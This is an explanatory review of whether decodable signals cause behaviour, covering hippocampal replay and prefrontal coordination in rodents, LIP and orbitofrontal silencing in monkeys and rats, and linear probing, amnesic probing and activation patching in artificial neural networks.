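Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2024), in *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, used nearly the same eight-arm maze as in their 2021 study. At one of the two central ports, the neurofeedback port, the rat had to hold its nose in place until it produced a large ripple, which triggered a tone and a food reward. At the other port, it waited for a similar time regardless of its ripples. As the researchers raised the size threshold for ripples, the rats learned to produce them more often. Before the reward, the ripple rate was about twice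 as high at the neurofeedback port as at the other.

The training increased the amount of replay without selecting its content. The rats received food for a ripple whether the cells represented the current goal, an old goal or an arm that had never held milk, and the replays covered much the same range of places as in the earlier study. So even if the rats had chosen differently after more ripples, the researchers could not have attributed the change to the replay of a particular path.

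*Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that targeted the content of hippocampal activity. Six rats first explored a Y-shaped maze so that a computer could map their place cells. They then stayed near a port in the centre, where walls hid the ends of the arms from view. A tone sounded when the decoded position was at the far end of the target arm, and the rat got milk if it poked its nose into the port within three seconds. The target stayed in one arm for three days, then moved to the other.

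All six rats earned the maximum of 75 rewards in at least some sessions. They represented the target about twice as often as in earlier sessions, when the researchers rewarded them for turning their heads. They did not represent the near end of the same arm more often, so they were not just representing distant places more often in general.

In 65% to 75% of the rewarded events, the decoded position was only at the target or jumped there from the rat's own position, rather than following a path. It traveled the length of the arm in only 1% to 4%. Only 6% to 11% of the events coincided with a ripple. Most occurred while the rat was still and there was no ripple, a state that researchers had not previously linked to representing distant places. Coulter and colleagues suggest that the content of ripples may be harder for rats to control.

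In this experiment the rat earned its milk by staying where it was, so it never had to choose a route. Adding a choice afterwards would not be enough to test whether the representation guides the choice, because the researchers would be randomising which representation they reward, not the representation itself. If the rat represented the left arm and then turned left, the training could have made that arm more attractive, or whatever prompted the representation could also have prompted the turn.

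In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023), rats first ran on a treadmill to a series of visible goals in a virtual arena. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill, and a computer moved each rat through the arena to whichever position it decoded from the rat's hippocampus. Three of the four rats learned to reach goals this way. Their trips took 15.1 seconds on average, longer than the 6.9 seconds they took when running, partly because the computer smoothed the decoded position over three seconds. In ten of 161 trials, the rats reached the goal without moving their bodies.

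In a second task, the rats stayed in the centre of the arena and used their hippocampal activity to move a virtual object to the goal and hold it there. Removing the brief population bursts in which replay usually occurs made no difference to performance. The rats must have been producing a slower representation that they could sustain for several seconds.

Changing the decoded position changed where these rats went only because Lai and colleagues had built a computer interface that linked the two. In an ordinary maze, the rat's own brain would have to pick up the hippocampal signal and turn it into a movement, a step the interface bypassed. The experiment does show that rats can produce place representations in pursuit of a goal, which a planner would need to do. Lai and colleagues say it remains unknown whether rats can control the content of replay in the same way.

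### Interventions just before a choice

Two other experiments changed hippocampal activity at about the right moment to affect choice. *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task* used light to inhibit CA1 while animals were in a start box, before they set off for a goal. The animals needed this activity when they located the goal relative to their surroundings, but not when they located it relative to their own bodies. The result links hippocampal activity before departure to map-based navigation. But the light inhibited most cells regardless of what they represented, and it also reduced ripples.

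*Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions* comes closer to changing particular content before a decision. Mice ran up the stem of a virtual T-maze while remembering which of two contexts they were in, which determined how they should choose. Researchers had earlier tagged hippocampal cells that were active in one context. Reactivating these cells while the mice were in the stem shifted the mice's choices in a way that depended on the tagged context.

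The researchers also tagged cells in another group of mice that were sitting in the dark and receiving rewards at random. Reactivating these cells in the stem brought the mice's choices to chance in both contexts. We would expect the same result from confusion, so the context-specific shift, which confusion would not readily explain, is better evidence that content matters. However, the content was a context, roughly equivalent to knowing which rule applies. The researchers did not decode or remove a path into one arm.

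### Activity that never occurs naturally

Artificial activity may affect an animal in ways that natural activity would not. In Robinson's experiment, individual cells responded less strongly to the light than they did when the mouse ran through their place fields, so the stimulation was not unusually strong. But the pattern of activity was unusual, because the cells fired in clusters and in an arbitrary order while other place cells represented the mouse's real position. The stimulation also suppressed some of those other cells, so the extra licking could have come from the added signal, the weakened competing signal or both.

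An artificial sequence can also fail to affect behaviour when a natural one would. Gillespie and colleagues note that natural ripples tend to occur when the cortex and the brain's chemical state are favourable, and that nobody knows whether ripples evoked at other times engage the rest of the brain in the same way. If a researcher imposed a right-arm path and the rat still turned left, the rat's brain might have been unable to respond to the path at that moment.

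Recording the imposed sequence and comparing it with natural ones would help, but a good match would be only partly reassuring. The decoder uses perhaps a hundred cells, a small fraction of those in the hippocampus. A sequence could decode as a perfect right-arm path while the unrecorded cells fired in a pattern that never normally occurs.

### Compensation

Animals can also compensate for an experimenter's changes. Gillespie's neurofeedback rats did so within seconds. They produced extra ripples before the reward, but then had fewer ripples at the port after it and left sooner, so their total for the whole visit was not significantly different from that of untrained rats.

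Sweeps would be even easier to replace. If sweeps alternate between the left and right arms at eight per second, a rat that pauses for two seconds produces about eight into each arm. Erasing one left-arm sweep would leave seven. A null result would therefore show little unless the computer had caught nearly all the left-arm sweeps.

Other brain areas may also take over from the hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports a test of this in Pfeiffer and Foster's task, where replay had matched the rat's upcoming route to the Home well. Researchers infused muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the hippocampus on both sides. The rats still learned to make short, quick trips Home, although they learned the pattern slightly more slowly in the early trials. The same dose severely impaired rats in a water maze, where they had to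 remember a recently learned location, so the drug was clearly working.

This finding weakens one of the best arguments that replay is used for planning. If rats can find new routes Home with almost no hippocampal activity, they do not need replay to do it. But rats with a working hippocampus may still use replay. A drug that lasts the whole session gives the rat time to switch to a strategy it would not normally use, such as heading for a familiar landmark. Disrupting hippocampal activity on randomly selected trials would make this switch less likely, because the rat could not predict when it would need another strategy.

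### What can drive behaviour and what normally does

If artificially activating hippocampal cells changes what an animal does, then those cells can affect behaviour, but their natural activity may not normally do so, or may have little influence when it does.

Barnstedt, Mocellin and Remy (2024), in *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior*, studied one possible route, the connection from the hippocampus to the nucleus accumbens, a region that helps select actions that lead to reward. They stimulated this connection with light, without choosing cells by their place fields. The four stimulated mice still moved their mouths more, as they do when licking, and slowed down.

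Barnstedt and colleagues found that hippocampal cells connected to the accumbens carried more information about licking and slow running than other hippocampal cells did. If Robinson's reward-zone cells included many of these, the light might instead have triggered licking directly, without first changing where the mouse thought it was. The effect of start-zone cells on running is harder to explain this way.

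Barnstedt and colleagues also silenced the connection as mice approached a reward zone they had learned. Five mice with the light-sensitive protein licked less just before the zone than five without it, although they did not collect significantly fewer rewards. Silencing is better evidence of normal use than stimulation because it removes activity the mouse was producing itself. Here it removed all the activity the connection carried, whichever places the cells represented.

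## Whether prefrontal and other cortex uses the signal

A left-arm path in the hippocampus can affect a rat's turn only if cells elsewhere in the brain respond to it differently than to a right-arm path. Researchers have looked for such a response mainly in the medial prefrontal cortex, which receives input from the hippocampus and helps rats adapt when the rules of a maze change. If the prefrontal cortex responds to only some hippocampal paths, counting all of them could hide the ones that influence the rat's choice.

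### Replay that the prefrontal cortex shares

In *Awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay mediates spatial learning and decision making* (2019), Shin, Tang and Jadhav recorded from CA1 and the medial prefrontal cortex while six rats learned to alternate between the outer arms of a W-shaped track. The rats learned the task over eight sessions in one day, and the researchers followed the same 216 hippocampal and 154 prefrontal cells throughout. They detected an average of 0.9 replays each time a rat paused at a food well, which it did for about ten seconds.

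At the centre well, where the rat has to choose an outer arm, hippocampal replay did not predict the choice. Of 293 forward replays there, 111 followed the route the rat then took, 91 followed the route to the other arm, and the rest showed runs towards the centre. Shin and colleagues report a P-value of 0.55 for the difference between 111 and 91. Testing the 202 outward replays against an even split gives about 0.16, which is not significant either. A classifier trained on the replays also failed to predict the turn at any stage of learning.

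Replay at the side wells represented the coming route more often than the alternative, by 169 events to 103, and predicted the coming route in the last three sessions. But the rat had little choice to make there, because both routes in this comparison end at the centre and only one starts at the well where the rat is standing. Replay often starts from the animal's own position, which could explain much of the difference, although not why the difference grew as the rats learned.

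To measure coordination, the researchers calculated how strongly each hippocampal cell's firing correlated with each prefrontal cell's during runs along a given route. They compared these correlations with those between the same cells during a ripple. A close match means the two regions fired together during the ripple much as they did on that route.

When the hippocampus replayed a route the rat took, coordination was stronger for that route than for the alternative (P = 0.032 at the centre well and 0.0075 at the side wells). When it replayed a route the rat did not take, there was no significant difference. Replays of routes taken were also more likely to count as coordinated (P = 0.02).

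The centre-well result combines forward replay of the next run with reverse replay of the run just finished, so only part of it concerns the coming choice. Shin and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed forward replay separately (P = 0.0058), but that analysis pooled the centre well with the side wells. For future routes, the difference appeared only late in learning, when the rats chose the correct outer arm about 84% of the time.

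### Selecting a path, or having already chosen

Although hippocampal replay often fails to match the next turn, it could still guide choice through coordination with the prefrontal cortex. Suppose the hippocampus produces both a left-arm path and a right-arm path during every pause, and the prefrontal cortex selects one. The turn would depend entirely on the selected path, but researchers recording only from the hippocampus would see both paths equally often and could not predict the turn. Shin and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the hippocampus searches through the available routes and the prefrontal cortex filters them.

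The same recordings would result if the rat had chosen before the replay. Suppose it has already decided to go left, and this makes prefrontal cells for the left route easier to excite. When the hippocampus replays the left route, matching prefrontal cells will then be active, so coordination will be stronger for that route than for the right one even though the replay had no part in the decision. Paying attention to the left arm, or remembering that it visited the right arm last, could have the same effect.

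Shin and colleagues point to evidence that hippocampal cells tend to fire slightly before prefrontal cells during replay. This makes it more likely that a signal passes from the hippocampus to the prefrontal cortex, but the rat could have made its decision seconds earlier. They suggest testing their account by selectively disrupting coordinated replay. The title of their preprint nevertheless describes replay as mediating decision making. The published title, *Dynamics of awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay for spatial learning and memory-guided decision making*, does not include this claim.

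Other recordings suggest that the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus do not always work together. In *Replay of Behavioral Sequences in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Rule Switching* (2020), rats on a plus-shaped maze had to switch between rules for finding food. The prefrontal cortex replayed whole runs while the rats were still, and its cells encoded how far a rat was between start and goal. World Wide's *Awake Immobility*, a summary of a talk on this work, reports that rats with more prefrontal replay switched rules better, whereas more hippocampal replay was associated with worse performance. It also reports that the two kinds of replay occurred independently.

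A sequence of relative positions fits a run into any arm equally well, so this form of prefrontal replay could not specify which arm to enter. It might instead help with the rule. Shin and colleagues looked for activity specific to each route, which may be why they found coordination.

Den Bakker and Kloosterman (2025), in *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning*, asked whether the prefrontal cells that carry information about a coming choice are the ones that respond to ripples. They recorded from six rats learning four rules on a plus-shaped maze. After a ripple, about 14% of prefrontal cells fired more, 5% fired less, and 81% showed no significant change. Prefrontal activity predicted the choice, but this did not seem to be mainly due to its response to ripples. The unresponsive cells carried more information about the rat's position (0.33 bits per spike)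 than the cells that ripples excited (0.22) or inhibited (0.11).

This does not rule out a contribution from replay. The researchers averaged each cell's response over all ripples, so a cell that responded only to left-arm replays might look unresponsive if most ripples represented something else. The journal's reviewers also found some of the paper's evidence incomplete, including the evidence that the prefrontal cells that represent distant places during ripples are separate from those that do so at other times.

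### Sweeps on the way to the junction

In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Wenbo Tang, Justin Shin and Shantanu Jadhav went on to compare the two regions during running, as nine rats learned the same alternation task. As the rats ran up the centre arm, hippocampal theta sweeps represented the two outer arms about equally and did not predict the turn. Prefrontal cells also fired in ordered sequences within each theta cycle, but these sequences favoured the arm the rat was about to enter and predicted its choice well above chance.

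In about a tenth of cases, Tang and colleagues detected a sequence in both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex during the same theta cycle. When the hippocampal sweep ran towards the arm the rat was about to enter, the prefrontal sequence usually did too, but there was no such match when the sweep ran towards the other arm. They checked that the match did not arise simply because most prefrontal sequences represented the coming choice.

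The prefrontal cortex could select from the options that the sweeps supply. It could also already encode the decision while the sweeps continue to alternate between left and right, as they would if the alternation were an automatic rhythm.

The hippocampus did contain information about the coming turn, although not in the sweeps. In 120-millisecond windows, hippocampal firing on the centre arm, including that of splitter cells, predicted the turn more accurately than prefrontal activity did.

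When a rat was about to enter the wrong arm, its prefrontal sequences favoured that arm about as reliably as they favoured the correct arm on correct runs. A signal of what the rat is going to do would show this pattern whether it causes the turn or follows from an earlier decision. However, while the rat was still at the centre well, the strength of joint replay for the coming route compared with the alternative predicted whether the choice would be correct.

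Tang and colleagues conclude that the rat probably chooses at the well and then maintains its choice as it runs. If so, most sweeps on the centre arm come too late to inform the decision, although they could still help the rat change its mind. Attention might also explain the link between joint replay and accuracy.

### Silencing the prefrontal cortex after ripples

One way to test whether the prefrontal cortex uses replay is to leave hippocampal ripples intact and inhibit the prefrontal cortex just afterwards. Den Bakker, Van Dijck and colleagues (2023), in *Sharp-wave-ripple-associated activity in the medial prefrontal cortex supports spatial rule switching*, did this in rats learning new sequences of visits on a three-armed maze. In separate conditions, they inhibited the prefrontal cortex directly after each ripple or after a random delay.

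The rats chose correctly less often when the inhibition came directly after ripples, and they were more likely to repeat moves that no longer worked. Both conditions silenced the same area, so a general disruption of prefrontal function would not easily explain the difference. Prefrontal activity just after a ripple evidently matters for learning a new rule.

Inhibiting the prefrontal cortex after ripples gives stronger evidence that it uses replay than coordination alone does. It also avoids interrupting whatever ripples do within the hippocampus, as stopping them would. But the inhibition followed ripples regardless of which path they represented, and it affected many runs in succession while the rats were learning. So the prefrontal cortex might have needed replay to choose the next arm, or to work out from recent visits that the rule had changed. Inhibiting it only after left-arm replays,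 on randomly selected pauses, would help separate these possibilities.

### Signals from the prefrontal cortex to the hippocampus

The prefrontal cortex also influences the hippocampus. Schmidt, Duin and Redish (2019), in *Disrupting the medial prefrontal cortex alters hippocampal sequences during deliberative decision making*, made prefrontal neurons in rats sensitive to a drug that reduced their activity. The rats performed a task called Restaurant Row, in which they ran round a loop with four feeders, each offering a different flavour. At each feeder, a tone signalled how long the rat would have to wait for food, and the rat could stay or move on.

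When the prefrontal cortex was disrupted, the rats hesitated and looked back and forth less often. They also had fewer theta sweeps, and the remaining sweeps were less orderly. The disruption affected the early part of each sweep, which represents the rat's current position, more than the later part, which represents places ahead. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the prefrontal cortex helps start the sweeps. Schmidt and Redish (2021) found that the same kind of disruption also altered ripples.

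Some planning theories require this kind of influence, because the prefrontal cortex would have to prompt the hippocampus to simulate a route before it could evaluate one. But this influence also makes the prefrontal cortex a plausible common cause of the hippocampal sequence and the rat's behaviour. The change in hesitation is also ambiguous, because having fewer sweeps might reduce hesitation, or hesitating less might give the rat fewer opportunities to produce sweeps.

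Ito and colleagues (2015) traced one route by which the prefrontal cortex could influence the hippocampus, through the nucleus reuniens, a small region of the thalamus that receives signals from the prefrontal cortex and sends them to CA1. As rats alternated between the arms of a maze, cells in all three regions fired differently on the shared stem depending on which way the rat would turn next. Damaging the nucleus reuniens, or silencing it with light, substantially weakened this difference in CA1.

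The rats continued to alternate accurately, so they evidently did not need the full hippocampal signal about their coming turn to choose correctly. We would expect this if the signal mostly reflected a decision made elsewhere.

However, the task was poorly suited to detecting a role in choice, because rats with hippocampal damage can still alternate when there is no delay between runs. A signal that contributes to harder choices could therefore disappear here without causing errors. Ito and colleagues also measured how strongly cells fired on the stem, rather than whether decoded paths ran into one arm or the other, so their result does not show that the rats could choose correctly without replay or sweeps.

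Adding a delay makes alternation depend more on the hippocampus. In *The ventral midline thalamus coordinates prefrontal–hippocampal neural synchrony during vicarious trial*, researchers suppressed the nucleus reuniens in rats performing a delayed alternation task. Some rats repeatedly entered an arm that had just given no reward, and hesitated more while making these errors. Theta rhythms in the prefrontal cortex and hippocampus also became less synchronised during the hesitation.

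This suggests that communication between the regions matters when the rat has to remember its last turn. The rats also looked back and forth more and still repeated their mistakes, which shows that a rat can hesitate without deliberating well. But suppressing the nucleus reuniens also disrupts other signals that pass through it, so the errors do not show that the rats had lost information about a particular path.

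### What a network model predicts

The network model by Jensen and colleagues predicts more specifically that replay should change prefrontal activity in a way that makes the rat more likely to take the replayed path if it turns out better than expected, and less likely if it turns out worse.

Suppose a rat thinks it has a 50% chance of finding food by going left. A replay of the left arm that reaches food has a value of 1, which is 0.5 above expectation, so prefrontal activity should shift towards turning left. A replay that leads to an empty well has a value of 0, which is 0.5 below expectation, so activity should shift away from turning left. If the two kinds of replay are equally common and have equally strong effects, these shifts will cancel out, and researchers who average over all left-arm replays could miss the effect.

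If the effect exists, sorting replays by their expected outcome should reveal it. Gillespie and colleagues made a similar comparison, between replays of current and previous goals, and found no sign that replaying a goal made rats more or less likely to choose it. The model's prediction might still hold in rats working out an unfamiliar route, which Gillespie's trained rats rarely had to do.

Jensen and colleagues tested directly whether the content of the simulated paths mattered in the artificial network. After the network had found the goal once, they made it run a fixed number of simulations before returning there. Its routes became shorter as the number of simulations increased, up to at least 15. When they ran the same simulations but replaced the results with zeros before the results reached the part of the network that selects actions, most of this benefit disappeared.

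An equivalent experiment in a rat would leave the hippocampal path intact but stop the prefrontal cortex from receiving its content. Silencing the prefrontal cortex after a ripple is fairly close to this, but it also stops everything else the cortex is doing at that moment.

Jensen and colleagues looked for signs of the same process in 37 recording sessions from Widloski and Foster's arena with movable barriers. They called a replay successful if it reached the Home well without passing through a barrier. Before trips Home, the first step of a replay matched the rat's next step more often if the replay was successful (P < 0.001). The difference was not significant before trips to an unknown well (P = 0.129), when the rat could not have known which replays were successful.

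A rat that already knows a good way Home might both replay it and take it, so this match does not show that the replay improved the choice. Jensen and colleagues therefore looked at pauses with at least three replays. Later replays in these pauses were more likely to reach Home, even though the rat had not moved. The P-values for the comparison with the first replay were 0.068 for the second replay and 0.009 for the third. This would make sense if each replay improved the rat's plan and the improved plan shaped the next replay.

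The effect could also arise if rats tend to stop replaying once a replay has reached Home, because pauses with three or more replays would then mostly be ones in which the early replays failed. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this, but consider it less likely to explain the whole effect because the rats had to wait 5 to 15 seconds for more food to become available, whether or not they had finished planning. The recordings came only from the hippocampus, so the researchers could not test whether prefrontal activity shifts after good and bad replays as the model predicts.

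### A parietal area that predicts monkeys' decisions

Neuroscientists have also found signals elsewhere in the brain that predict a choice without being necessary for it. A well-known example is in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the monkey parietal cortex. When a monkey watches moving patterns and reports their direction with an eye movement, many LIP cells gradually change their firing as the evidence builds up. Their activity closely predicts the monkey's decision, and for years many researchers thought LIP might be where the brain accumulates the evidence.

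Katz and colleagues (2016) tested this by recording from LIP and the middle temporal area (MT), which processes visual motion, and then silencing the same groups of cells with muscimol. MT activity was only weakly correlated with the monkeys' choices once the motion itself was taken into account, whereas LIP activity was strongly correlated with them.

Silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, but silencing LIP had no measurable effect on their accuracy, even though LIP activity predicted their decisions better than MT activity did. Silencing LIP did change which target the monkeys looked at when they were free to choose either one, so the drug was working there.

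Zhou and Freedman (2019) objected that this experiment mainly tested LIP's role in choosing where to look. They found that silencing LIP did worsen monkeys' decisions when the visual stimulus was in the part of the visual field that the silenced cells represent, and had a smaller effect when only the eye-movement target was there. LIP may therefore help monkeys evaluate what they see, even if its activity while they prepare an eye movement is less important.

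Another objection is that other areas may have taken over. Katz and colleagues looked for this and found that performance was stable over trials and sessions. But Jeurissen and colleagues (2022) silenced LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys, which biased their decisions at first. The bias then faded while the cells were still silent. The monkeys recovered partly within a session and partly over several sessions, which suggests that unaffected areas were compensating.

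Averaging over a session can hide a short-lived effect. If silencing an area lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points for the first 50 of 500 trials and had no effect afterwards, the session average would fall by only 2 points. Researchers therefore need to look at the earliest trials, and at each animal's first sessions with silencing.

Recovery shows that good performance without an area is weak evidence that the area has no role when it is working, but it does not show that the animal normally relies on the silenced area as much as the recordings suggest. The same caution applies to Ito's rats, particularly those with permanent damage to the nucleus reuniens, whose brains had time to adjust before the recordings.

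### Value signals for choosing or learning

A signal can also be necessary for good decisions without guiding the decision in progress. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) studied this in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe where cells carry information about expected rewards. An animal could use these signals to compare its options before choosing, or to learn afterward from the difference between the reward it expected and the reward it received.

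Most tasks make these uses hard to separate because the animal chooses among the same things whose values it learns. In a two-step task used by Miller and colleagues, a rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. One of two outcome ports then lit up, and the rat went there for a possible drop of water. Each choice port usually led to a particular outcome port, but sometimes to the other. The chance of water at each outcome port changed from time to time without warning.

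The rat therefore had to learn the values of the outcome ports and use them to choose between the choice ports. If the left choice port leads to outcome port A 80% of the time and to port B 20% of the time, its value is:

Q(left) = 0.8 × V(A) + 0.2 × V(B)

Suppose the rat expects water on 80% of visits to A and 20% of visits to B. The left choice port is then worth 0.68, and the right one, with the opposite probabilities, is worth 0.32. The rat needs to compare these two values to choose a port, but to learn from a visit to A it needs V(A), the 0.8 it expected there.

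Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex mostly carried information about the values of the outcome ports, and much less about those of the choice ports. Silencing the area with light around the time of the outcome made the rats worse at using what had happened when they chose on later trials, but silencing it while they were choosing had no clear effect.

Miller and colleagues conclude that these value signals drive learning but do not directly drive choice. The silencing was brief and unpredictable, so compensation is less of a concern. A small effect on choice could still have gone undetected, and rats might rely on the area more when their options are less familiar.

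The same researchers had reported in 2017 that silencing the hippocampus with muscimol made rats' choices in this task depend less on knowledge of which port leads where. This is evidence that the hippocampus supports planning in a broad sense. But the drug acted throughout the session, so the rats might have needed the hippocampus to choose, to learn from each outcome, or both. Briefly silencing the hippocampus at different points in the trial, as Miller and colleagues later did with the orbitofrontal cortex, would help distinguish these possibilities.

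## Linear probes and information a network does not use

Researchers can examine an artificial neural network far more easily than a rat's brain, because they can record every unit and change any unit by an exact amount. They still find signals that predict the network's answer without affecting it.

### A probe that reads an unused copy

The networks discussed here process their input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next. If h stands for the activations at one layer, a linear probe estimates a property of the input as

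ŷ = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The product w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. Researchers fit w and b to examples whose correct answers they know. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

The probe's fit does not depend on what later layers do with h. Suppose a network takes a description of a T-maze as input and outputs "left" or "right". At one layer, h consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are both +1 when the food is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The later layers output "left" whenever h₁ is positive and do not use h₂.

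A probe with w = (0, 1) and b = 0 reads only h₂ and predicts both the food's location and the network's answer every time. If a researcher changes h₂ from +1 to −1, the probe's output flips, but the network still answers "left". The food's location is a common cause of h₂ and the answer, like the remembered goal in the T-maze example.

The same can happen with longer lists of activations. If the next step in the network computes v·h, then adding a × w to h changes the result by a × (v·w). The change is zero whenever v and w are at right angles, however accurate the probe is.

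A researcher also cannot tell from a probe's accuracy which copy the network uses. A probe with w = (1, 0) reads the copy the network uses, and one with w = (½, ½) averages the two. Both are as accurate as the first probe.

### Control tasks and removing a property

Probing flourished between 2016 and 2019. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers trained probes to predict syntactic categories, sentence length and other properties, and built a large catalogue of the information that activations contain.

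John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) pointed out that a probe might succeed because of its own capacity to memorise. They proposed checking this with a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network cannot have learned these random labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

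Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a case in which a probe was nearly as accurate on a control task with random labels as on the real task. At one layer, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov (2020) found accuracies of 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, a selectivity of only 5.6 points. But they also measured how much data it took to convey the labels with the help of the activations, and found that it took 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones. The activations evidently made the real labels much easier to learn, a difference that was barely visible in the accuracies.

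Control tasks resemble the shuffles that neuroscientists apply to decoded paths. Both help show that the recorded activity contains the information, but neither shows whether anything downstream uses it.

Sion writes that Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) showed that probes can be highly accurate at detecting properties a network does not need for its task. One reason is that training improves a network's answers but does not necessarily remove information the network does not need. Barez and colleagues note that activations can also contain information left over from earlier processing.

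Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested for use by removing a property and measuring how the network's behaviour changed, a method they called amnesic probing. For a property with two values, the removal step is

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. This subtracts the part of h that lies along w, so the probe's output becomes the same for every input.

In the two-number example, h is (1, 1) when the food is on the left. Removing the direction (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), and the network still answers correctly. Removing (½, ½) leaves (0, 0), and its answer no longer depends on where the food is. Two equally accurate probes could therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about whether the network uses the food's location.

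Elazar and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe, removed its direction, and fitted a new probe to what was left. Repetition helps in the example because a second round would find the remaining copy in h₁, and removing that copy would disable the network. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions, since deleting enough of any activations will harm a network. They concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how important the property is for the task.

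The results of removing a property can still be misleading. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may use the property even if its behaviour does not change, because the removal left traces or because another pathway carries the same information. The removal may also have damaged something else, which could explain a change in behaviour.

### Counting shapes in an image

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing with intervention throughout one network, a vision transformer. The network cuts an image into square patches and keeps a separate list of activations, called a token, for each patch. At each layer, a process called attention moves information between tokens. The network takes its final answer from an extra token, CLS, which does not belong to any patch.

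Huang and Chang had trained the 12-layer network to count between one and ten black shapes in simple images, and it made no errors on images it had not seen before.

They used activation patching to test whether a token affected the answer. They ran the network on two images, copied a token's activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. In one pair, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square.

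In the early layers, copying the rectangle's token into the second run changed the answer from 1 to 2, much as if the second image had contained the rectangle. In the middle layers, copying the square's token had the same effect, even though both images contained the square. Copying it in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square's token must therefore have contained information about the rest of the image, but linear probes recovered the count only poorly from such tokens.

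In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding information to the CLS token in the middle layers, which would override the copied information.

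Some of this follows from the network's design. An object token can affect the answer only if attention carries its information to the CLS token, so anything it contains after the last such transfer cannot have any effect. But object tokens seem to have stopped affecting the answer before that point. In another pair of images, the first contained a rectangle and three squares, and the second only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token at layers 6 to 8 (numbering from 0) raised the answer from 1 to 2. Copying it at layer 9 had no effect, although two more layers of attention followed.

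This example also suggests that the middle-layer tokens did not specify the full count. If the rectangle's token had contained the full count, copying that token should have raised the answer to 4. Even copying the tokens for the rectangle and two of the squares together never produced a 4. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 image pairs.

The middle layers may still have encoded the count, despite the low probe accuracy there. Each probe used one randomly chosen token per image, so it could have missed a count that was spread over several tokens or encoded nonlinearly. Patching replaces all the information in the token, so it cannot show which information changed the answer.

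### The features behind a truth probe

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down a single probe direction to find which parts affected a language model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, factual statements to label "True" or "False" and instructed it to answer incorrectly. A linear probe on the layer 20 activations ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time.

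They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a sum of features. Each feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a strength fᵢ that varies with the input, and only a few of the 16,384 features are active at once. The probe's output, leaving out the constant, is then approximately

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w·dᵢ)

A feature therefore contributes a lot to the output only if it is both aligned with the probe and strongly active. A feature with an alignment (w·dᵢ) of 0.9 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and a strength of 2 contributes 0.6.

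Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change in a feature would shift the model toward "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. They then removed sets of 16 features and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in probe output |
|---|---|---|
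| Largest contribution to the probe (alignment and activity) | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both alignment and sensitivity | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's output three times as much as removing those that ranked high on both lists, but changed half as many of the model's answers. It also disturbed the activations more, removing 13.9% of their size compared with 5.7%. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the changed answers were not a sign that it had broken down.

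In a separate comparison, removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers. The decodable direction therefore did have a causal effect in this model, and the paper's title overstates its results. The features that contributed most to the probe, which the researchers chose without looking at the model's answers, had nearly as large an effect. The failure came from judging features by alignment alone, without checking how active they were.

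When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 features that ranked high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model's accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to have pushed the model towards saying "True", whether or not that was correct.

The gap between the sets shrank when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features high on both lists then changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment. The results come mainly from one model and one layer, so the percentages may not apply to others.

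### Steering what comes next

Some researchers have trained probes to predict what a network will produce later, which is closer to decoding a future path. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four language models write 500 stories each. They divided the stories into events and labelled each event by whether it involved a change within a character, between characters or in the outside world. They then used the model's activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events.

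In all four models, the probes beat a baseline based on label frequency for at least the next four events. However, the next event was the only one for which they beat both of the main predictors that used only the text so far. That text might therefore explain the longer-range predictions. For example, a quarrel makes a later reconciliation more likely, and a reader could predict this without knowing anything about the model's activations.

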